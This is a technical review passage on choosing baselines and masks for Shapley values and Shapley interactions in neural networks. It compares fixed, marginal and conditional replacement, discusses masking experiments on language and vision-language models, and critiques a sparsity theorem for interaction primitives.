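In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) choose the baseline according to how the model's user makes decisions. If a bank rejects applicants whose predicted probability of default is above 0.5, a prediction of exactly 0.5 gives it no reason to decide either way. They call this threshold the neutrality value and look for a baseline input that produces it.

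Many inputs usually put the model's output exactly at the threshold, so a fairness condition also requires every variable to be at a comparable point in its own distribution. In a single-layer model, a larger x_j raises the output if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. For a number p between 0 and 1, the candidate baseline sets variables with positive weights to their p-th quantiles and all others to their (1 − p)-th quantiles. This gives the model's lowest output at p = 0 and its highest at p = 1. If the output changes continuously in between, it must equal the threshold at some p.

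For example, suppose the log-odds are 3x_1 − x_2 − 0.5, with both variables spread evenly between 0 and 1. The candidate baseline is (p, 1 − p), which gives log-odds of 4p − 1.5. This is zero at p = 0.375, so the baseline is (0.375, 0.625). An applicant's Shapley values then add up to the applicant's distance from the decision threshold, in log-odds.

A neutral baseline is harder to find for networks with hidden layers. Izzo and colleagues treat each unit as a small single-layer model and work backward from the output, which produces many baselines instead of one. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. They tested the method on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of credit-card defaults. Of the five baselines compared, only the neutral baseline made the absolute log-odds fall steadily to zero as they removed features. This result is nearly guaranteed,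 since the neutral baseline has log-odds of zero by design. A second test retrained the model without the features that each method ranked highest and measured the loss in performance. The neutral baseline did best on the credit-card data, but averaging over baselines sampled from the dataset did best on the synthetic data.

Neutrality and simplicity are separate criteria. In the product example with a threshold of 0, the baseline (2, 1) is neutral because the first factor is zero, but it gives two interactions, −2w for p and 3w for the pair, while (2, 3) gives only one. If we add 5 to the function, (2, 3) is still the simplest baseline, but the output there becomes 5, so it is no longer neutral. The neutral baseline is a good choice for explaining a yes-or-no decision. It has no obvious advantage for finding structure inside a network, and Izzo and colleagues did not extend it to regression,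 where there may be no threshold.

### The return to fixed stand-ins

Ren, Li and colleagues also adjusted baseline values to make interactions sparser, but more recent studies have largely gone back to fixed ones. These studies include the 2025 work of Cheng and colleagues, from the same research group, and the 2026 language-model studies by Qin, Wang, Lou and their colleagues.

This is probably partly because these studies compare networks or follow one network through training. A baseline learned separately for each network would change along with the network, so a difference in interactions could come from either. Learning a baseline is also harder for text. A column in a table can have its own baseline value because it means the same thing in every row, but the fifth word of a sentence may be "not" in one input and "film" in the next. A learned baseline for text would need either one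 vector that suits every word or a separate vector for each word in the vocabulary.

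## The case for averaging over many replacement values

In a table of loan applicants, an income of zero describes someone who earns nothing, and the mean income describes a typical applicant. Neither value indicates that the income is unknown. Some researchers conclude that no single value can represent a missing feature, so they replace the masked income with many different values, run the network on each, and use the average output as v(S).

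The replacement values can come from two main distributions. Marginal replacement ignores the kept variables and usually copies values from random rows of the dataset. Conditional replacement uses only values that fit the kept variables. If the kept columns describe a 19-year-old student, marginal replacement will sometimes insert a surgeon's salary, while conditional replacement will insert the incomes of 19-year-old students. In symbols,

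v_marg(S) = E[f(x_S, X_(N∖S))] and v_cond(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

where f is the network's output, X is a random row of data, and E is the average over such rows.

### One product, three interactions

Suppose the function is x_1·x_2 and the input is (1, 1). Half the rows in the data are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the two variables are always equal.

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
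|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| v(2) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| v(12) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley value of each variable | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The difference comes from the v(1) row, where the fixed baseline sets x_2 to 0, marginal replacement sets it to 0 or 1 equally often, and conditional replacement always sets it to 1, because x_1 = 1 implies x_2 = 1. The conditional interaction is negative because either variable alone reveals the other. Marginal and conditional replacement give the same Shapley values, so the single-variable scores do not show that the interactions differ in sign.

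The gap between the marginal and conditional interactions depends on the correlation ρ between the variables. If each variable is 0 or 1 equally often, the marginal interaction is (1 + ρ)/4 and the conditional one is (1 − 3ρ)/4. Both equal 0.25 when the variables are independent, but the conditional interaction falls to zero when ρ = 1/3.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) use the same product in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* to distinguish two versions of marginal replacement. Copying all the masked values from one row preserves the correlations among them and gives a v(∅) of 0.5. Drawing each masked value from a different row destroys them, which lowers both v(∅) and the interaction to 0.25.

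### The probability argument for conditional replacement

A classifier's output estimates the probability of a label Y given the whole input. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, propose that v(S) should estimate the probability of Y given only the kept variables. The laws of probability link the two:

P(Y | x_S) = Σ over all values of x_(N∖S) of P(Y | x) · P(x_(N∖S) | x_S).

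Substituting the network's output for P(Y | x) gives conditional replacement. Covert and colleagues prove that this is the only rule consistent with a given data distribution. A fixed baseline also obeys the laws of probability, but only for an artificial distribution that puts all its mass on the baseline values.

This argument applies to probabilities, but most of the interaction studies described earlier use log-odds. Suppose two replacement values give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99. The average probability is 0.745, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.07. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 2.30, or a probability of about 0.91. An experimenter who wants v(S) to represent the prediction from partial information therefore has to average the probabilities and then convert the result to log-odds.

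### Effects for variables the network never reads

The main objection to conditional replacement is that it can give credit to a variable the network does not use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with the function f = x_1 and the same pair of identical binary variables. At (1, 1), the four conditional outputs are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, as for the product. The unused variable x_2 therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.25, and the pair gets an interaction of −0.5. Marginal replacement gives 0 for both.

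Conditional replacement evaluates the network only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where x_1, x_1·x_2 (AND) and "x_1 OR x_2" have the same outputs, so it can't distinguish a network that depends only on x_1 from one that computes an AND or an OR. Marginal replacement also evaluates the network at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and gives these three functions interactions of 0, 0.5 and −0.5, respectively.

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement with a causal argument. The network's inputs cause its output, so an input's effect is what happens to the output when someone sets that input by hand. Setting one input leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, and averaging over that distribution is marginal replacement. The causes of age or income in the real world don't matter, because the argument concerns only the numbers that enter the program. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper had defined v(S)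 by conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement is the correct definition and that attempts to improve the approximation were a mistake.

Their experiments add little to this argument because the result follows from how they defined the correct score. They used linear functions and took the correct score for a variable to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is exactly the score marginal replacement gives for a linear function. Marginal replacement therefore came closer to the correct scores than conditional replacement did, on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data.

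Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of ten variables, but conditional replacement gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They warn that an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden variable could wrongly conclude that it does.

Defenders of conditional replacement reply that its scores reflect a model's dependence on the information each variable carries, "rather than its algebraic dependence", a view quoted in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). These scores could be useful to the same auditor, since a model that never uses a forbidden variable may still rely on a close proxy for it. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) repeats the common summary that marginal explanations are "true to the model"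 and conditional ones "true to the data".

Marginal replacement is better for finding out whether a network combines its inputs, because it can distinguish an AND from a function of one variable. But in the example, it does this using only the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs that never occur in the data, so training didn't directly constrain those outputs. Averaging over real values therefore doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem.

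### Functional ANOVA: choose the removal rule, then the index

Functional ANOVA, a statistical method, splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each variable, and a joint effect for each larger set. Let v_x(S) be the output at input x when only S is kept. The effect of S is whatever the effects of smaller sets leave unexplained:

f_S(x) = v_x(S) − Σ over all T ⊂ S of f_T(x).

The same recursion determines the Harsanyi dividends. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) proves that f_S(x) equals the dividend of S at x, whichever removal rule defines v_x. So f_S is the function that maps each input to the dividend of S at that input.

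Fixed baselines, marginal replacement and conditional replacement therefore produce three decompositions of the same function, which makes them directly comparable. For x_1·x_2, the joint effect of the pair is

- (x_1 − b_1)(x_2 − b_2) with a fixed baseline b,
- (x_1 − μ_1)(x_2 − μ_2) + σ_12 with marginal replacement, where μ_1 and μ_2 are the means and σ_12 is the covariance.

Conditional replacement adds terms that depend on how well each variable predicts the other. These terms can appear even when the function is additive. If x_1 and x_2 are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the function x_1 + x_2 has a conditional interaction of −ρ(x_1 + x_2). With ρ = 0.5, the interaction at the input (1, 1) is −1.

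Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that conditional and marginal replacement coincide if the variables are independent. If the function is also multilinear (linear in each variable while the others stay fixed), both coincide with a fixed baseline at the mean.

Their guide for practitioners treats the removal rule and the index as separate choices. The removal rule determines how much the data distribution affects the result, and the index determines how much of the larger sets' effects is assigned to a smaller set. That share ranges from none, for the dividend, to all, for the second difference with every other variable present. A paper that reports "Shapley interactions" has specified the index but not the removal rule. *GRANITE* (2026) extends this framework to other masking operations.

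In one experiment, Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a model to the function 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1·x_2 + x_1·x_2·x_3. They included a fourth variable, x_4, that was not part of the function. All four variables were normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input was (1, 1, 1, 1). When the correlation between variables was 0.9, conditional replacement gave all four similarly large individual effects. For the exact function, these effects are 6.5 for each of the first three variables and 6.4 for x_4. With marginal replacement or a baseline of 0, the effect of x_4 is 0.

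### Marginal interactions are averages of fixed-baseline interactions

Let v_b(S) be the output when the masked variables take their values from a fixed baseline b, and let I_b(S) be the resulting dividend. Marginal replacement draws a complete row b from the data and uses its entries for whichever variables are masked. The distribution of b is the same for every S, so v_marg(S) = E_b[v_b(S)]. Substituting this into the dividend formula gives

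I_marg(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) E_b[v_b(T)] = E_b[Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v_b(T)] = E_b[I_b(S)].

The middle step uses only the fact that a sum of averages equals the average of the sums. In the first example, the row (0, 0) gives the product an interaction of 1 and the row (1, 1) gives it 0, so the marginal interaction is their average, 0.5.

The same proof works for any index that is a weighted sum of outputs, including the Shapley interaction index. It fails for conditional replacement, because the distribution of b then changes with the kept set. It also fails if the experimenter averages probabilities and then converts them to log-odds, because the conversion isn't linear.

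Positive and negative interactions can cancel when averaged. Suppose the data contain the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) equally often, and the input to x_1·x_2 is (1, 1). The first row gives an interaction of (1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 1 and the second gives (1 − 2)(1 − 0) = −1. Their average, the marginal interaction, is 0, even though the function is a pure product. When the variables are independent, the marginal interaction of this function is 0 at every input where either variable equals its mean.

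An averaged interaction is at most as strong as the average of its absolute strengths under the individual baselines. Averaging can also increase the number of nonzero interactions, because a set that interacts under only one baseline usually keeps a small share of that effect in the average. A marginal explanation can therefore look weaker and less sparse than the fixed-baseline explanations it averages. By recording the dividends for each sampled baseline as well as their average, experimenters can check whether effects of opposite sign have cancelled without making extra network calls.

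### What the averages cost

Fumagalli and colleagues used 512 background rows for marginal replacement in their experiments. With ten variables, this raises the number of model calls from 1,024 to about 524,000. At the speeds Delaunay measured for language models, explaining one input would take roughly 4 to 15 hours.

Using the same sampled rows for every masked input is important for high-order interactions. The estimated dividend is then the average of 512 fixed-baseline dividends, and its error shrinks as the number of rows grows. If each masked input uses a fresh sample instead, the separate sampling errors accumulate in the dividend, as independent output errors do.

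Conditional replacement is harder still, because it needs a different distribution for every kept set. The obvious method is to average over the rows that match the kept values, but continuous variables rarely match exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose values appear nowhere else in the data. Keeping any one variable then leaves only the input's own row, so v(S) = f(x) for every non-empty S. This makes v an OR over all the variables, so every non-empty set gets a dividend of the same absolute size, whatever the network computes. Counting nearby rows as matches avoids this, but they found that the scores changed with the definition of "nearby" and had no clear way to choose one.

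Most alternatives use a second model. A generative model can fill in the masked part of an image, and each completed image then goes through the original network. The measured interactions therefore depend on which completions the generative model tends to produce. If it always fills in a dog's head when given a dog's body, masking the head will hardly change the original network's output.

Another option is a surrogate, a network trained to predict the original network's output from randomly masked inputs. With squared error as the training loss, the best prediction is the conditional average E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], so one call to the surrogate replaces hundreds of calls to the original network. In practice the surrogate makes errors, and computing high-order dividends magnifies them.

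Covert and colleagues also prove that a network can learn conditional averages directly if its training randomly replaces inputs with a placeholder and its predictions are the best possible. Using the placeholder would then give the same answer as conditional replacement. BERT's [MASK] token is close to such a placeholder, but a film-review classifier built on BERT would also need to be trained on masked reviews.

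Researchers are still working on how to estimate conditional averages. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, call direct estimation infeasible in moderate and high dimensions, and instead fit a simpler model with only main effects and pairwise interactions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tables, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops a statistical estimator for continuous variables.

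### The reply from users of fixed baselines

A fixed baseline takes little compute, and anyone who knows its values can reproduce the result. Sundararajan and Najmi also see it as a way to specify what the input is compared with. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age and other unchangeable traits. Those variables then get no score, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. They acknowledge that choosing and interpreting a baseline takes effort, and recommend averaging over random baselines when no single baseline is an obvious choice.

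Averaging also requires choosing what to compare the input against, though this choice is less visible. Drawing replacement values from all applicants makes a different comparison than drawing them only from approved applicants, and can produce different interactions. Researchers who use marginal replacement therefore have to publish their background data, just as those who use a fixed baseline have to publish the baseline.

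Using the mean as a fixed baseline is meant to approximate the average output with a single call to the network. Covert and colleagues describe two assumptions behind this: independence, which makes the conditional average equal the marginal one, and linearity, which makes the output at the average input equal the average output. But a linear function of independent variables has no interactions, so these assumptions don't help when measuring them. The multilinear condition of Fumagalli and colleagues is more helpful because it allows products of different variables, but it still requires independence. Without independence, as in the example with identical binary variables, a baseline at the mean can give 0.25 when the marginal average is 0.5.

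Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, justify the mean for a narrower class of problems. Their method splits an image into quadrants, scores each one, and subdivides only those that matter. They assume that an image is positive whenever at least one part contains the target, such as an infected cell in a blood smear. If a kept patch contains the target, the output is close to 1 whatever fills the rest. If no kept patch contains it, the output is close to 0, provided the mean patch doesn't look like a target. They also argue that distant patches are roughly independent, since one cell reveals little about another far away.

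These conditions fail when the patches are too small. In Teneggi and colleagues' malaria images, 5 by 5 pixel patches showed too little of a cell for the network to recognize it, and the explanation failed. For data that don't meet the conditions, they recommend approximating the conditional distribution instead. Their main assumption also treats the network as an OR over patches. That is fine for locating infected cells, but if the aim is to find out which interactions the network uses, it assumes the answer.

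## How much do measured interactions change when the mask changes?

The choice of mask can create an interaction or remove it entirely, even in a network with two inputs. Suppose two pixels, p_1 and p_2, both have the value 0.5. Each feeds one hidden unit, h_i = ReLU(p_i + 0.5), and the output is ReLU(h_1 + h_2 − 1). On the unmasked input, both hidden units and the output equal 1. The table compares masking that sets pixels to zero with masking that sets hidden units to zero, as in feature-map masking.

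| Variables kept | Pixels set to 0 | Hidden units set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only the first | 0.5 | 0 |
| only the second | 0.5 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each variable | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The difference comes from the hidden bias of 0.5. A black pixel (0) leaves its hidden unit at 0.5, so two black pixels together add up to the 1 that the output unit subtracts. Restoring either pixel then adds 0.5 to the output, whether or not the other is present. Zeroing a hidden unit removes the bias too, so one active unit only just reaches the threshold and the output stays at 0 until both are active. Without the bias, zeroing a pixel would also zero its hidden unit, and the two methods would agree.

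For a pixel baseline b between −0.5 and 0, the interaction is −2b, so the same network and input can produce any strength from 0 to 1. The Shapley values stay at 0.5 throughout, so comparing only these single-variable scores would not reveal that the mask made a difference.

The better answer depends on the images the network receives. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the hidden units never fall below 0.5, and the output on every possible image is p_1 + p_2. The AND then appears only because the experimenter inserted hidden values that no image can produce. But if preprocessing subtracts the average color, pixel values can be negative and some real images switch a hidden unit off, so the AND is part of how the network treats real images. Zero is therefore a natural baseline after a ReLU only if real inputs produce it.

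Setting the hidden units to 0.5, the value that a black pixel produces, would reproduce the first column exactly, so masking at a hidden layer isn't itself the problem.

### Omission and attention masking in text

Few studies compare interactions across masks, and most of the evidence concerns single-variable scores. Ren and colleagues measured how much interaction strength remained after masking under four baselines, and Fumagalli and colleagues compared removal rules on a known function. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) make the most direct comparison for language models in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*. They measured how much premises helped Llama 3.2-3B predict a claim, using 325 claims from student essays, each with exactly two supporting premises.

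The output is the log-probability of the claim, in bits per token. The gain from a premise is the output with that premise available minus the output with neither premise available. Goodall and colleagues hid premises by deleting them (omission) or by blocking the claim's attention to them (attention masking). The second differences in the table are calculated from their average gains.

| Bits per token | Omission | Attention masking |
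|---|---|---|
| Gain from premise 1 | 0.84 | 6.68 |
| Gain from premise 2 | 0.82 | 6.51 |
| Gain from both | 1.34 | 6.74 |
| Second difference | −0.31 | −6.45 |
| Redundancy | 0.63 | 6.36 |
| Synergy | +0.32 | −0.09 |

Redundancy and synergy come from partial information decomposition, a method that splits the information from several sources into shared, unique and joint parts. Goodall and colleagues define the redundancy of two premises as the smaller of their separate gains. It follows that

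synergy = second difference + redundancy = gain from both − larger of the two separate gains.

Synergy is positive whenever the weaker premise adds anything to the stronger one. The second difference is a stricter test, positive only when a premise helps more alongside the other than it does alone.

Switching from omission to masking reversed the sign of the synergy in 59% of the triplets, each made up of a claim and its two premises. Goodall and colleagues note that masking would have reversed their main finding, that premises contribute synergistically. The average second difference kept its sign, since the premises overlap under both methods, but it became about 20 times as large.

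They attribute the inflated gains to word positions, because hidden text still pushes the claim further along the sequence. This can't be the whole explanation, since a shift that affected all four outputs equally would cancel out of every gain. All three gains rose by more than 5 bits, so the output with both premises hidden must have fallen relative to the other three. That output cancels out of the synergy, which is a difference between two gains, but appears once in the second difference, so the synergy moved by only 0.4 bits while the second difference moved by 6.1. The likely cause is therefore the input with both premises hidden, where the claim's first words have almost nothing to attend to.

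Omission also lets the second premise attend to the first when both are present, whereas masking blocks attention between them. Some of the change in synergy may come from this difference rather than from the hiding method. Blocking attention between the premises in both conditions would remove the ambiguity.

Omission also has problems. As a control, Goodall and colleagues paired each claim with premises from other essays. On average, one unrelated premise made the claim about 0.1 bits per token harder to predict, but two together made it 0.18 bits easier. That gives a second difference of about +0.39 for unrelated texts, which they suggest comes from general effects of joining two texts. The −0.31 for real premises is therefore better compared with +0.39 than with zero, which makes the overlap between real premises look stronger.

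The result also depends on the model. With omission, average synergy was positive in all three models tested. But the average second difference, which is synergy minus redundancy, was negative for Llama (−0.31) and positive for Mistral-7B (+0.51) and Phi-3-mini (+1.03).

### Six ways to hide part of an image

The widest comparison of masks in a recent model covers single-variable scores. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues tested six methods on Qwen3-VL-4B, which answers questions about images, in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026). They used 100 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture, and estimated Shapley values from 1,000 masked inputs per question.

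The value function measures how far the visible words and image regions move the model toward the answer it would give without the image. Each question's bias score combines the average Shapley value of its words with that of the image regions. Roughly, a positive score means that the words move the model toward its text-only answer more than the image moves it away.

| Method | Mean score | Mean score, wrong answers | Rank correlation with attention masking | Distance from text-only answer |
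|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | −0.330 | +0.181 | – | 0.37 |
| Padding-token embedding | −0.439 | +0.034 | 0.986 | 1.45 |
| Mean embedding | −0.608 | −0.154 | 0.947 | 1.38 |
| Black patches | −0.570 | −0.148 | 0.986 | 2.72 |
| Gray patches | −0.426 | −0.030 | 0.971 | 3.27 |
| Blurred patches | −0.363 | +0.138 | 0.982 | 3.14 |

All six masking methods rank the questions in nearly the same order, so the choice of mask hardly matters for finding the questions on which the model relies most on text. The size of the score varies more, and its average is almost twice as large with the mean embedding as with attention masking.

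The sign also changes for wrong answers. When the model is wrong, it appears to rely on text with attention masking but not with black patches. These differences in sign are weak evidence because the averages come from few questions. The reported means imply between about 6 and 19 wrong answers out of 100, depending on the method, even though all six methods should have the same number.

The last column reports a rare direct test of whether masking an input has the same effect as removing it. A vision-language model can run without any image, so Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues could compare its answer in that case with its answer when a mask hides the whole image. They measured the distance between the two answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. Attention masking comes closest to having no image, and the black, gray and blurred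 images are much further away. This makes sense for POPE, because a black picture gives the model good reason to answer that it contains no dog, whereas without a picture the model has no evidence either way.

The high rank correlations don't show that interactions would agree as closely. In the two-pixel network, the Shapley values were identical under both masks while the interaction went from 0 to 1. The bias score also averages over many words and regions, which can hide further changes. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used attention masking to hide the question's words when they tested the black, gray and blurred images, so those three methods differ only in how they treat the image.

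### [MASK] against padding

In an older paper, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) compared BERT's output when every word is replaced by the [MASK] token with its output when every word is replaced by the padding token. They needed a baseline for a gradient-based attribution method and wanted the output at that baseline to be close to zero.

| Sequence length | Output, all [MASK] | Output, all padding | Difference |
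|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

They did not measure interactions, but the table gives v(∅), which is part of every dividend. It is added in dividends of even order and subtracted in those of odd order. At length 100, switching from [MASK] to padding raises v(∅) by 1.05. If no other output changed, this would raise the dividend of each of the 4,950 pairs by 1.05 and lower the dividend of each individual word and each triple by the same amount. In practice the partly masked outputs would change too and could offset some of the shift.

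Sinha Roy and Kundu concluded that [MASK] is the better baseline. Their results support this for long inputs, but at length 1 the outputs for the two tokens are about equally far from zero, and at length 10, a common size in interaction studies, [MASK] still gives 0.48. Also, an output near zero shows only that the model favors neither class, and the input may still carry information.

### Masking at a later layer

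In a transformer, attention masking can start at any layer. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) tested several starting layers in a small Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The method reveals patches one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the output most. This choice accounts for both the patch's own effect and its second difference with the patches already visible.

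Sumiyasu and colleagues judged each starting layer by how quickly the classifier's accuracy rose as patches appeared in the chosen order. Masks that began at earlier layers did better. However, the accuracy test removed patches at the input, so it favored masks that act in nearly the same way. The experiment also compared the order in which patches appeared rather than the strength of any interaction, so it doesn't show how much a measured interaction changes from one layer to the next.

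A later mask should do worse because the visible patches have already absorbed information from the hidden ones. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced this process for single visual cues, such as the water behind a bird. They ran a classifier on an image with the cue and on a matched image without it. At each layer l, they replaced the hidden states at the cue's location with those from the matched image, and calculated

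W_l = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue).

A value of 1 means the replacement undoes the cue's whole effect, and 0 means it undoes none of it. Wang and Lu found that the replacement still works after the cue's trace has started to spread beyond its original location. It stops working at greater depth.

Masking a late layer may therefore leave much of a hidden region's influence in place, and the experiment will measure interactions only among what remains. The earlier feature-map experiments mask the first or second ReLU, where this leakage is probably small. In those layers, the replacement value is likely to matter more than the depth. One alternative to zero, from Wang and Lu, is to copy the features that the network produces when the patch is black. In the two-pixel network, this removes the interaction.

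### Why the results differ

Two masks can give different interactions because one of them carries information. For example, a black picture is evidence that no dog is present, so the measured effect of the hidden variable is partly the effect of its replacement. If the network can run without the input, a comparison like the one by Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues can detect this.

Masking may also produce an input the network never learned to handle. The output may then be erratic without favoring any particular answer. The claim with both premises hidden is a likely example. Erratic outputs distort the measured interactions most when they enter many calculations, as v(∅) does.

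The remaining possibility is that both masks work as intended but set up different comparisons. The function x_1 · x_2 · x_3 is known exactly, yet its dividends differ between baselines of 0 and 1, so neither misleading information nor poor training can explain the difference. Masking at a late layer also differs from masking at the input, because it leaves in place any information from the masked inputs that has already spread through the network. The two measurements need not agree in these cases, and improving the network or the mask would not remove the difference.

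These causes can overlap. The darkness of a black patch is unwanted information if the experimenter wants to compare the image with no image, but not if they want to compare it with a darkened one.

### How to tell the causes apart

An experiment could separate them by controlling how networks encounter masks during training. Three networks could learn to classify pictures assembled from patches according to a known rule, with black and gray patches as the two masks. They would train on the same pictures and labels, but with different patterns of masking.

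| Masked patches in training | What disagreement between the masks would show |
|---|---|
| Any number, black or gray at random | The masks set up different comparisons |
| The same, but gray is more common in one class | Any increase comes from information in the mask |
| At random, but never more than two per picture | Any increase comes from unfamiliar inputs |

When masks are placed at random, neither color predicts the class and every combination is familiar to the network. Black and gray masks should then give nearly the same interactions, because the network learns that both mean "missing". The same design could compare masking pixels with masking at a later layer, and those two methods might still give somewhat different interactions.

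Any such test also needs a measure of how much interactions vary when the mask stays the same. Qin and colleagues found that when a trivial formatting change altered a language model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Some of this instability may arise because fitting the split into AND and OR parts can produce different solutions. If changing the mask reversed the sign of half the interactions, that would mean little without a control in which only the formatting changed.

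A researcher could fine-tune one copy of an existing model on randomly masked inputs and another on complete inputs, for the same number of steps. If two masks then give similar interactions in the first copy but not in the second, the original difference probably came from information in the masks or from inputs unfamiliar to the model. This would not reveal the correct interaction in the original model, however. Covert and colleagues showed that training on randomly masked inputs moves the outputs toward conditional averages. The two masks would therefore give similar results because the fine-tuned copy had learned to treat both as missing data, which the original model may never have done.

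## Do sparse interactions describe the network or the measuring procedure?

Quanshi Zhang's group reports that, for a given mask, a few dozen interactions can closely reproduce a network's output on all 2^n masked inputs. Ren, Gao and colleagues conclude that these interactions are the network's basic inference patterns, which they call interaction primitives.

Dividends can exactly reconstruct any table of outputs, so the evidence that they describe the network has to come from sparsity, which a random table lacks. If the outputs for all masked combinations of ten variables were independent and random, roughly two-thirds of the 1,023 dividends would exceed 5% of the largest one. In the networks that Ren, Gao and colleagues tested, about 3% to 5% did.

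### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues also try to prove that such sparsity should be common. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all sets S of m kept variables. The theorem has three conditions.

1. For some M smaller than n, every set of more than M variables has a dividend of zero.
2. ū(m) never falls as m rises, so the network is on average at least as confident when it sees more of the input.
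3. For some positive p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m. With p = 1, for example, an input with half its variables kept must retain at least half of the average gain.

The result limits R_k, the number of interactions of order k whose strength is at least τ:

R_k ≤ [ū(1) / (τ|η_k|)] · |λ_k n^(p+δ) + a_(⌊p⌋−1) n^(⌊p⌋−1) + … + a_0|.

Here η_k is the sum of all order-k dividends divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it is close to zero when positive and negative dividends nearly cancel. The coefficient λ_k lies between −1 and 1, and each a is smaller than n in absolute value. If δ is small and the dividends cancel little, the bound grows roughly as n^p, while the number of possible sets, C(n, k), usually grows much faster.

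The proof first relates the averages to A_k, the sum of all order-k dividends. A particular set of k variables lies inside a random set of m variables with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so for m ≥ M

ū(m) = Σ from k = 1 to M of [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A_k.

Conditions 2 and 3 keep each average between 0 and m^p · ū(1). Writing the equation for m = n, n − 1, …, n − M gives M + 1 equations in M unknown totals. Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the totals, then express each total in powers of n. Each interaction above the threshold adds at least τ to the summed absolute strength, |A_k|/|η_k|, so the number of such interactions is at most that sum divided by τ.

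They compared the bound with measured counts for three language models, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They also tested a small network on a table of data about television news. The threshold was 5% of the strongest interaction for the language models and 10% for the small network.

| Model | Average number of salient interactions | Average bound | Sentences that meet condition 2 |
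|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 | 90% |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 | 85% |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 | 87% |
| Five-layer network | 54 | 229 | – |

The counts are far below the 1,023 possible sets, and the bound is four to seven times too high. Sentences that failed condition 2 still had only 43 to 80 salient interactions on average, so the condition isn't necessary for sparsity. The bound also can't predict sparsity, because computing η_k requires the dividends that the bound is supposed to count.

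A relative threshold can make the list of interactions look shorter than it is. If one word has a dividend of 10 in log-odds, the 5% rule discards every interaction weaker than 0.5, even though a change of 0.5 is enough to raise a probability from 50% to 62%.

### A dense function that meets the conditions

The three conditions don't guarantee sparsity either. Suppose a function of ten variables outputs 0 when all of them are masked, 0.9 when one is kept and 1 when two or more are kept. The average output never falls as more variables are kept, and condition 3 holds with p = 1. The dividend of a pair is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.8, and that of a triple is 1 − 3 + 2.7 = 0.7. A set of k variables has a dividend of 1 − k/10 if k is odd and −(1 − k/10) if k is even.

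The tenth-order dividend is therefore zero, so condition 1 holds with M = 9, the value that Ren, Gao and colleagues used in their experiments. But the dividends of all 1,022 smaller sets exceed 5% of the largest. Dividends of the same order have the same sign, so cancellation within an order doesn't explain the result.

The theorem is still correct for this function because the three conditions don't keep δ small. Solving for the totals means adding and subtracting averages with large coefficients, so modest averages can produce large totals. At order 5 the bound is 2,800, which is no constraint because only 252 sets exist.

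Ren, Gao and colleagues list exceptions to their result, including a large OR, a sine of the summed inputs, and judging whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of 1s. They regard such cases as unusual and argue that sparsity comes from the task, because a useful classifier has to work on partly hidden objects. The measured counts are better evidence for sparsity than the theorem is.

### All three conditions depend on the mask

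Every condition concerns the network's outputs under masking, so the same network can meet a condition with one baseline and fail it with another. For example, the two-pixel network described earlier meets condition 1 with M = 1 when the mask zeroes the pixels, but not when it zeroes the hidden units.

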